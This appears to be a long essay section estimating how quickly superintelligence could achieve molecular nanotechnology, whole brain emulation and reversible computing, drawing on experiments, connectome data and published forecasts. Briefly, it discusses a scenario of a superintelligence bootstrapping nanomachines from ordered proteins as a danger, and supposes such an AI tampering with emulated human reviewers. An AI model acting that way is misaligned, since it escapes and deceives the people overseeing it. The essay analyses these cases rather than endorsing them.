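The team turned the usual microscope upside down. It stood small tool molecules on a silicon wafer and brought a flat silicon chip towards them, so that each molecule acted as a needle. Metal needles differ from one another at the tip, whereas chemists can make any number of identical molecules. The first tool had three legs, a cage made mostly of carbon and a germanium atom that held a pair of carbon atoms. An iodine atom capped the pair to stop it reacting too early. The experiment then went as follows:

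1. The researchers removed the iodine with a voltage, which left the carbon pair ready to bond.
2. They moved the chip until the chosen spot faced the tool, with an error of less than a tenth of a nanometre.
3. They switched off the voltage and pushed the two together, and the carbon bonded to a silicon atom in the chip.
4. They pulled the chip away. Either the carbon pair came off the tool and stayed on the chip, or the tool tore out the silicon atom.

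If neither happened, they pushed a little harder and tried again.

The tool left its carbon pair on the chip in 107 of 197 reactions (54%). Calculations could not predict the result, because the bonds on either side of the pair differ in strength by less than 1%. The chemists then made a tool with shorter legs and with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, in place of germanium. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and in all 100 at 77 K, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

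With the first tool, the researchers could plan only about five steps before something went wrong. With the second, they removed about ten atoms in sequence. A push occasionally knocked loose a second silicon atom, but they could pick it up with another tool. A related paper, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), describes building carbon structures on hydrogen-coated silicon.

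This partly supports both Smalley and Drexler. Pushing molecules together gave the wrong reaction about half the time, much as Smalley had warned. But the chemists solved the problem by changing the tool, as Drexler had suggested, and they needed nothing resembling an enzyme. Still, reliably removing silicon atoms is only one of the reactions on Smalley's short list.

### What a factory would still need

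The second tool succeeded in all 163 attempts, but a tool that failed 1.8% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. At that failure rate, a sequence of 1,000 steps would succeed less than once in fifty million attempts. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the researchers can find out only by making many more attempts.

A factory would also have to be much faster. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One device that placed a million atoms a second would take more than a trillion years to assemble them. Finishing in three days would require about 200 trillion devices, which nobody could make one at a time. If the devices could copy themselves, one could become that many in only 48 doublings. Drexler's proposal depends heavily on such copying, and no experiment has come close to achieving it.

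Several other things are missing:

- tools that a machine can reload, since each of the Ottawa tools carries a single pair of carbon atoms
- solid objects more than a few atoms thick
- moving parts, such as gears and bearings
- large numbers of tools that work at the same time

According to titotal, the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to show that mechanosynthesis works, then assemble complicated structures, then run many assembly devices in parallel, and finally build a factory. The group hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to see commercial factories by 2030. The Ottawa experiments amount to roughly the first stage, though on silicon rather than diamond. They also show that titotal's 2023 judgement that this kind of research was "fairly dead" is out of date.

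### How long people would take

Early forecasts were very optimistic. In a 1999 passage quoted by titotal, Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler's 1995 estimate for the arrival of molecular nanotechnology was around 2015, and he himself guessed no later than 2010. Drexler's circle was sometimes more careful. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a 1991 book Drexler co-wrote, called the timetable unpredictable and said it would depend on what people did with their time and money.

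| Forecaster | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Drexler, 1995 | 2015 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | no later than 2010 |
| Nanofactory Collaboration, 2000s | commercial factories by 2030 |
| Hanson, 2013 | 100 to 300 years |
| Snodin, 2022 | about 2110, if it is possible |
| titotal, 2023 | at least 60 more years, if ever |

The later forecasters had seen earlier predictions fail, which may be why they gave much later dates. Snodin has a relevant doctorate and had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject, but he called his figures "very made up". He also allowed for the chance that AI would speed up development, so his date is not a pure baseline for progress at human speed.

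Snodin guessed that the field had come about 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take another 315 years, so his date of 2110 assumes a large acceleration. Spending has plenty of room to grow. He thought the world was spending only $10 million to $100 million a year on work aimed fairly directly at the goal, partly because the first steps have few commercial uses. He considered scanning probes less promising than proteins, but he thought surprisingly fast progress with probes was perhaps the most likely way for his forecast to be wrong. The 2026 experiments are a small step in that direction.

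All of these dates depend on the technology being possible. Ribosomes prove that tiny machines can assemble molecules, but Snodin's estimates depend on how ambitious the machine is. He gave even odds that a fast, stiff system working in a vacuum is possible, and a 5 to 25% chance that one could make a wide range of products cheaply. He put the chance at 20 to 70% if softer or less mechanical designs with the same manufacturing ability also count.

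### From proteins to factories in weeks

Yudkowsky has described a much faster route that is essentially a sped-up version of Drexler's 1981 plan. A reader quotes one version in the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a copy of titotal's essay. In this version, a superintelligence works out which proteins would assemble themselves into a simple molecular machine and orders them from commercial laboratories. The machine builds a better one from other materials, and after a few such generations the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky has suggested this might take days or weeks.

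Since Yudkowsky first proposed this, AI has made protein structures far easier to predict, so the first step now looks more plausible. But a protein with the right shape may not work as a machine part. Ordering and testing a new protein takes at least a week. If each of four generations of machines worked at the first attempt, the plan might take a month or two. Fifty consecutive rounds of tests would take about a year, and five hundred would take nearly ten. A superintelligence could run many tests in parallel, but it could not test the second machine until the first one worked.

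titotal had a more basic doubt about the protein route. The difficult chemistry lies in making hard materials, and a soft protein machine doesn't obviously help with it. A computer-controlled needle holds a tool more steadily than a wobbling protein can. Designers could try to avoid the problem by building everything from softer materials. However, as a reader called Muireall pointed out, machines without great stiffness would work much as cells do, with molecules drifting about, steps that often fail and constant repairs. They might still be remarkable machines, but they would lose much of the speed and precision that made Drexler's factory attractive.

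#### The defenders' answers

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the slow progress of human researchers was mostly irrelevant, because he wanted to know what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He thought there was an 80% chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible in principle, and a 95% chance if it could use any material. His "wild" guess was a 50% chance that the million superintelligences would build something like a nanofactory, but he put the chance of a diamondoid one at only 5%.

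titotal put the chance that a diamondoid factory is possible at all between 0 and 10%, because one unworkable step would be enough to ruin it. He agreed that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is very probably possible. The two disagreed most about laboratories. titotal thought that human staff would hold the AI to a human pace, and that building an automated laboratory to replace them would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo expected AI to direct the staff closely and to have an automated laboratory within a year or two. Either way, even the defender's estimate is a matter of years rather than weeks.

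Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid", because it made people worry about the missing chemistry, and now preferred "covalently bonded", which covers far more materials. Readers on LessWrong argued about whether the change should count against him. One compared it to predicting that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, learning that the boilers are sound, and then blaming a sandbar. The ship may still sink, but the prediction deserves a little less confidence. Another replied that the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do. That reply is a fair defence of the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but a weaker defence of a timetable, because the time needed depends on the route.

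### What a computer could work out

If a superintelligence could design every part correctly by calculation, it would mostly not have to wait for experiments. Past attempts to simulate mechanosynthesis suggest that this would be hard. titotal describes a simulation in which a germanium tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same tool worked every time, so at least one of the simulations was wrong. Blue's germanium tool left its carbon behind about half the time in an experiment, but it had a different design and worked on silicon, so the result can't settle which simulation was right.

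They disagree because nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for more than a few atoms. Physicists use approximations, which are good enough for many purposes but unreliable when two outcomes require nearly the same energy. A good calculation can also take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader reasonably answered that an AI could wait that long, and another, also reasonably, that AI might find much better approximations. An AI could also avoid reactions whose outcomes require similar energy and choose ones that strongly favour one outcome, as the Ottawa chemists did when they replaced the germanium.

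| Question | Could calculation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is a finished part stable and stiff enough? | mostly |
| What shape will a designed protein take? | often, though it still needs a test |
| Which of two closely matched bonds will break? | not reliably with present methods |
| Will a tip or surface survive repeated use? | only partly |
| Why did yesterday's experiment fail? | rarely without looking at the equipment |
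| Does a tool fail less than once in a billion uses? | no, someone has to count |

The last row shows how much the pace could change. To be reasonably sure that a tool fails less than once in a billion uses, researchers would need about three billion successes in a row. At one attempt a minute, this would take 5,700 years. A machine that made a million attempts a second could do it in 50 minutes. Experiments would be slowest at the beginning, when researchers have only a few delicate instruments, and could become extremely fast once the first good machines worked. Superior thinking would help most early on, if it could find a route that needs few experiments.

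Of the published estimates, Snodin's comes closest to quantifying the speed claim. He gave a 40% chance that advanced nanotechnology would follow by 2040 if it is possible and if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived before then. He put the chance of such AI by 2040 at 16% and the chance that the nanotechnology is possible at 50%, which gave a 3% chance that both would arrive by 2040. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in time, his other figures would give 20%. In a comment on titotal's essay the following year, Snodin added that nanotechnology would probably come relatively late among the inventions of a world with superintelligence, though perhaps still quite soon in calendar time.

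## Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Its design can be copied from an existing brain, whereas nobody has a complete design for a nanofactory. Copying a brain may not require understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation* that a sufficiently complete list of a brain's parts, with rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, would reproduce the brain's behaviour, even if nobody could explain it.

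Their paper is a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where the guests included Hanson, Freitas and Merkle. It divides the work into three tasks:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices under a microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. Turning the images into a model. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) and estimates how each part behaves.
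3. Running the model on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings.

An emulation has to produce the right behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

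### How much detail a brain needs

A program that emulates an old games console reproduces the console's logic without simulating the voltages in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains also have a level below which the details don't matter. They wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such level.

They considered eleven levels and, for eight of them, estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time. The earlier dates in the table are based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later ones on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

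| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | the firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | chemical concentrations in each part | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
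| 8 | states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Most people at the workshop thought that a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. A project with a billion dollars could reach each level 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other. (The roadmap's own inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, which would add four to six years to its dates.)

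Enough time has passed to check the forecast for level 4. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022 and cost about $600 million. For that budget, the supercomputer trend predicts about 2009 and the slower trend for ordinary computers predicts about 2024, so the slower trend was nearly right. For a billion-dollar project, the slower trend predicts level 5 in about 2049 and level 6 in about 2068.

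The largest AI data centres are more powerful than Frontier for some purposes. They have hundreds of thousands of chips, each capable of more than 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, for a total of over 10²⁰. But they might not run a brain model well. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware problems for models of mammal brains are now memory and the speed of the links between chips. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single chip can manage, but also one or two terabytes of memory. The best chips have less than 0.3 terabytes.

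At the same rates per neuron, a human brain would need less than half of Frontier's speed and up to 2.6 of its about nine petabytes of memory. Human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons, so the true requirement is probably higher, but computing power no longer looks like the main obstacle at level 4. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected a lack of computing power and of money for scanning to hold the field back. The overview page of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* instead identifies a shortage of experimental data as the bottleneck.

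### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of human brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The table gives the main results so far.

| Tissue | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 300 | about 5,000 | all |
| Adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | all |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% |
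| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | 16,000 | about 150 million | less than 0.0001% |

Mapping the nervous system of the worm C. elegans took 15 years. The biologist John White and his colleagues tried to trace its neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and did the work by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs. They also had to combine slices from several worms, so their map doesn't describe any individual animal.

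In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of one female fly, using another team's images. Software traced the neurons, then fly laboratories, two central teams and volunteers around the world corrected its mistakes. The fly's brain contains about 130 million synapses, and more than half still lack an identified neuron on at least one side.

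The mammal samples are less finished. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons in the mouse tissue that the MICrONS project mapped. They have fully checked 104 neurons in the human sample, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy.

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm, in today's money, and about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

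#### Storing the images

The images of the human sample fill 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the images of it would fill:

*1.4 petabytes × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 zettabytes*

A zettabyte is a million petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues get a similar figure, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction. Hard drives for 1.7 zettabytes would cost about $34 billion at $20 a terabyte. AI compression methods have shrunk such images up to 128-fold, which would cut the cost to about $270 million.

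The laboratory may not need to keep the images. The roadmap estimates that a level 4 model of the same brain takes up 8 petabytes, about 200,000 times less than the images. If software could trace the neurons reliably as the images came in, the laboratory could delete each batch once it was traced. It would then have to trust the tracing, because the slices can be hard to photograph again.

#### What a whole mouse brain would cost

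According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. People would then have to correct the tracing of its 70 million neurons, which would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

AI may already have removed most of the cost of correcting tracing errors, which was the larger expense. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest tracing software makes at least ten times fewer errors of the most important kinds, which brings the cost of correction down to about the cost of the imaging. The imaging still requires five years of microscope time.

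A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Imaging it with the same microscopes would take 240,000 microscope-years, so finishing in five years would require 48,000 microscopes and cost roughly $500 billion to $700 billion.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells in great detail but very little of their chemistry. A connectome therefore leaves out most of what decides how a brain behaves:

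- how strongly each synapse affects the next neuron
- which chemicals each neuron releases, and which ones it responds to
- how easily each neuron fires, which depends on tiny channels in its surface
- signals that travel outside the synapses, such as hormones and neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons release)
- the rules by which synapses change when an animal learns

In 2023 researchers stimulated the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and measured how more than 23,000 pairs of neurons influenced each other. Signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals into the space around them.

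Maps also differ between individuals. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. An average map might produce a generic worm, but copying a particular person would require a map of that person's own connections.

Other kinds of microscopy may reveal some of the missing information. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly until an ordinary light microscope can show individual synapses. Unlike electron microscopy, the method can also label particular proteins. In mouse cortex, it now resolves details of about 20 nanometres.

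Other properties are easier to learn from a living brain, but nobody has recorded all the neurons of any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, and they are usually too slow to catch single spikes (the brief pulses with which most neurons signal). In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep recording whole mammal brains extremely difficult. They therefore suggest working out the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying those rules to larger brains, though nobody knows how well rules from a fly would carry over to a person.

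### Testing the models on a worm

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. As of 2026, nobody has emulated even the worm C. elegans, although its wiring map was published in 1986.

The volunteer project OpenWorm began in 2011 and has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. In 2024 a Chinese team went further with BAAIWorm, which models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and feeds information from the simulated body back to them. The simulated worm wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. However, the researchers adjusted the strengths of the model's connections until its activity matched recordings from real worms, so the match is weak evidence that the model works the way a real worm's nervous system does. It also has only one main behaviour, whereas real worms learn, sleep and search for mates.

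Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. To reach two minutes, the researchers would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Part of the difficulty is specific to worms. Many of their neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of them. A worm's brain also moves and deforms as the worm crawls, which makes it hard to track individual neurons.

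### Testing a model of the whole fly brain

The best evidence that wiring alone can predict a good deal comes from the fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) describes a working model of more than 127,000 neurons built from the fly connectome. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses its charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers took nearly all the settings from earlier work and chose only one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse.

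The researchers first stimulated the model's sugar-tasting neurons. In every run, this activated a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the fly's proboscis so that it can eat. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. The model's success therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then predicted the effect of switching on each of 106 types of neuron, and tested the predictions on live flies by activating their neurons with light.

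| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted yes | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no | 4 | 91 |

The model was right 95% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 87% of the time. It found 10 of the 14 types that work and raised only one false alarm.

The model failed to predict that a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding. Phantom probably works by silencing a neuron that normally inhibits others, which has no effect in the model because all its neurons are already silent at rest. The model also missed a type called Usnea. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were switched off. The model doesn't include neuropeptides, and it doesn't simulate learning or hunger.

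### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and starts to eat, while a simulated brain flickers beside it. The chief executive then announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body that other researchers built. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body, and converts it into instructions such as "walk" or "turn left". Programs that learned to imitate real flies then move the legs. Engineers chose some of the conversions by hand, and the visual activity shown in the video hardly affected what the fly did.

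Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objected that a few simple rules, such as "if there is dust, groom", would have produced much the same video. A real fly controls its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon's model had none of them.

Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate between them. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a virtual body is connected to the right brain model.

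Reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but found weaknesses in the study. The researchers hadn't checked whether a random network would do as well, and a worm's nervous system produces crawling rhythms that might also help a fly to walk. Eon's Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model, told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that the fly was "not a full blown copy". The brain-emulation group Carboncopies has called for agreed tests so that companies can't simply declare success.

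Maps that include the nerve cord already existed when Eon released its video. Zanichelli and colleagues list a 2025 map of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes another, first released as a preprint in 2025. Much of a fly's behaviour comes from local circuits spread through the nervous system rather than from a central controller, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. Eon's shortcut of reading a few command neurons therefore looks even cruder, but such maps should allow a better model.

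### What faster thinking could shorten

Superintelligence would help most with the parts of the work that happen on computers.

| Task | What mainly limits it | Could a superintelligence shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons in images | software and computing power | yes, and AI has already begun to |
| Fitting a model to existing data | software and computing power | yes, if the data contain the answer |
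| Designing better microscopes and stains | ideas, then prototypes | the design, but less of the testing |
| Building scanners | factories and skilled workers | partly |
| Photographing the tissue | number and speed of the scanners | only by improving or adding scanners |
| Recording living brains | animals and instruments | by recording more animals at once |
| Finding out how memories last for months | months | hardly |

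Recording live animals is slow, but many small animals can be recorded in parallel. Recording the 8,400 worms for 16 minutes each, a typical length in recent work, would take about 2,200 hours. A hundred automated microscopes could finish that in a day. Nobody could do the same with people, because recording single neurons requires brain surgery, and doctors make such recordings only in patients who need the surgery anyway.

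A superintelligence might also reduce how much researchers have to measure. It might find that a synapse's strength can be inferred from its visible shape, or that neurons fall into a few hundred types whose members behave so alike that one measurement per type is enough. AlphaFold found similar patterns in existing protein data, but data on both the wiring and the activity of the same brain are still extremely rare, so a superintelligence would probably have to start by collecting more.

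Scanning a human brain would remain a large industrial project even if microscopes became a hundred times as fast. The 240,000 microscope-years would fall to 2,400, so scanning one brain in a year would require building and maintaining 2,400 instruments. Such a speedup is conceivable, because light microscopes have already photographed entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, although less sharply.

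Whole brain emulation might not require molecular nanotechnology, since slicing a brain and imaging the slices with microscopes could be enough. Bostrom listed uploading as an application of nanotechnology in 2003, and the 2008 roadmap predicted that nanotechnology would speed up emulation.

Emulations would also be easier to mass-produce than drugs or nanofactories, because once the first one worked, making more would mean copying a file and finding hardware to run it on.

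### Forecasts

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that, if level 5 is enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. Their estimate depended mostly on computing trends. A year later the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate a rodent's brain, said that people could build a human brain in ten years, but no one did.

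More recently, the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, said human brain emulation was "likely a few decades away". According to the overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful models of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, may be possible within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse within two years, and calls that timetable ambitious.

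Past brain maps give another rough baseline. From the worm in 1986 to the fly in 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled every 4.3 years. At that pace, a map of a human brain would arrive around 2107. However, progress on the fly was faster. A partial map from 2020 had about 20,000 complete neurons and the 2024 map had seven times as many, so the number doubled every 17 months. At that pace, the human map would arrive around 2051. A trend based on two points is very weak, and neither estimate accounts for the amount of tissue per neuron, which is about a hundred times greater in humans than in flies. An emulation would come later than the map.

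Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Ten times as many people and scanners could make emulation possible considerably sooner, without any help from AI.

Few writers have given dates for emulation after superintelligence. Bostrom's lists imply that it would come quickly but give no number of years. Amodei considered uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but thought it would probably take longer than the 5 to 10 years covered by his forecast for medicine. In the AI 2027 story, by contrast, robots scan human brains in 2030.

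Amodei's caution seems reasonable, though a shorter time is conceivable. Suppose a superintelligence designs a much faster scanner almost at once and needs a year to build a working prototype. It spends two more years testing models on flies, fish and mice, while factories build 2,400 scanners. Scanning a human brain takes another year, and correcting the model takes one more. The total is five years, but this estimate assumes that level 4 or 5 is enough and that preserved tissue contains all the necessary information. If the mouse tests showed that the scanner had missed an important protein, much of the work would have to start again.

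Somebody would also have to judge whether the emulation was accurate. A superintelligence could probably imitate a dead person from letters and recordings well enough that relatives might not be able to tell the difference. The test would therefore have to assess the model's conversation and also compare its internal activity with that of living brains.

### Researchers who run on computers

An emulation of a scientist could itself speed up research. Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, described a society of emulated people, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that ems would arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, perhaps in about a century.

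In his scenario, companies scan many people but mostly run copies of the few hundred who are best at their jobs. An em can copy itself, give the copy a task that takes a few hours, and end or retire it afterward. A typical em runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain. The economy doubles roughly every month, and the era may last only a year or two of calendar time, though the ems experience it as much longer.

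At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated researcher would do a year of thinking in under nine hours and a four-year doctorate in a day and a half, though it would still have to wait for experiments. On the roadmap's figures, one emulation at this speed would need 10²¹ operations a second at level 4, which would take about a thousand Frontier supercomputers. A single Frontier uses roughly a million times as much electrical power as a brain, so a society of emulations would depend on far more efficient computers.

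AI has improved much faster than brain emulation since Hanson wrote his book. If superintelligence comes first, ems would add little to its research, because it would be faster and cleverer than they are. Ems might still help people who did not trust the superintelligence, since fast copies of human experts could review its designs. But if the superintelligence had built the ems, it could have tampered with them.

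Emulated brains could also replace patients in some experiments, which would shorten one of the delays in medicine. A six-week antidepressant trial would take about an hour at 1,000 times human speed. However, the trial would need a model that includes the brain's chemistry (level 6), which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate takes ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

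## Reversible computing

An ordinary computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. A reversible computer would recover much of the energy from each step of a calculation and reuse it in the next, but only if it avoided erasing information. Physicists worked out the theory between the 1960s and the 1980s. Engineers have since built small chips that recover some energy, but nobody sells a reversible computer yet.

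### What it costs to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must produce heat. A bit can be 0 or 1. To erase it, a machine sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Physics doesn't allow the difference between those states to disappear, so it passes into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. The least heat this can produce is:

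*minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2*

*T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, as before, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-watt bulb uses enough energy each second to erase about 350 billion billion bits at this minimum.

In 2012 the physicist Antoine Bérut and his colleagues tested Landauer's principle with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. The team erased this bit by lowering the barrier between the traps and pushing the bead into the same trap regardless of where it started. Erasing more slowly produced less heat, but the average levelled off at Landauer's limit. The experiment confirms the minimum heat produced by erasing a bit, but it doesn't show that a useful computer can avoid erasing.

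### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic gates routinely erase information. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. When all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the gate loses 1.19 bits on average.

A reversible gate needs as many outputs as inputs, and each combination of inputs must lead to a different combination of outputs, as ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs.

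| First two inputs | AND gate | Toffoli gate, third input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Every row of the last column is different, so the outputs always determine the inputs. In *Conservative Logic* (1982), Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli used a similar gate, which swaps two bits if a third is 1, to show that reversible gates can compute anything ordinary gates can.

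The difficulty is that the extra outputs pile up. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts that Landauer had thought of keeping a record of every operation, but gave up because the records would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his younger colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing anything:

1. Run the program forwards and keep a record of every step.
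2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which turns the record back into blank memory.

Copying the answer erases nothing because the memory it is written to was known to be blank. At the end, the machine holds only the original input and the answer. The method takes twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold the whole record while the program runs.

Bennett showed in 1989 that a program can use much less memory if it takes more steps. It saves copies of its state at a few moments, called checkpoints, and recomputes the other states when it needs them. The table shows this tradeoff for a program that would normally take 1,024 steps.

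| Checkpoints in memory at once | Total steps | Times as many steps as normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 |
| 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 11 | 59,049 | 58 |

The extra steps use energy too, so a program that takes four times as many steps saves energy only if each step uses less than a quarter as much. Programmers can avoid some of these extra steps because certain operations are already reversible. For example, if a program replaces one of two numbers with their sum and keeps the other, it can recover the replaced number by subtraction.

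### Charging a circuit slowly

Today's chips lose far more energy moving electric charge than Landauer's limit requires. A chip stores a bit as charge on a capacitor with capacitance *C*. To write a 1, an ordinary chip connects the capacitor to a supply at the full voltage *V*, and charge flows in through the wiring and transistors, which have resistance *R*. This wastes ½*CV*² as heat, however low *R* is. The capacitor stores another ½*CV*², which turns into heat when the bit goes back to 0.

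Adiabatic charging avoids most of this waste by raising the supply voltage gradually. If the ramp lasts for time *t*, the current is CV/t, and a current *I* produces heat of I²R each second. The total is:

*heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²*

*RC* is roughly the time the circuit takes to charge when the full voltage is applied at once. Raising the voltage gradually over 100 *RC* loses a hundredth of *CV*² as heat, one-fiftieth of the ½*CV*² lost in ordinary switching. When the supply lowers its voltage again, the charge flows back into the supply.

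Slow charging only works well if the logic is reversible. To drain a capacitor gently, the supply has to start at the capacitor's own voltage, so the circuit needs another signal that shows whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the circuit has already erased that information, it can only dump the charge. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that erasing a bit in such a circuit therefore dissipates a full CV², hundreds of thousands of times Landauer's limit. Reversible logic can thus save energy long before chips approach that limit.

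Some engineers doubt that reversible logic saves much more energy than slow charging alone. A forum commenter, colanderman, put the extra saving at perhaps 20%. Michael Frank (mikepfrank), who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, replied that this was misleading. If slow charging saves 79% of the energy and reversible logic raises that to 99%, the remaining loss falls from 21% to 1%, so the chip can do 21 times as much work with the same power. His arithmetic is right, but the 99% was only an illustration, and no working chip has come close to it.

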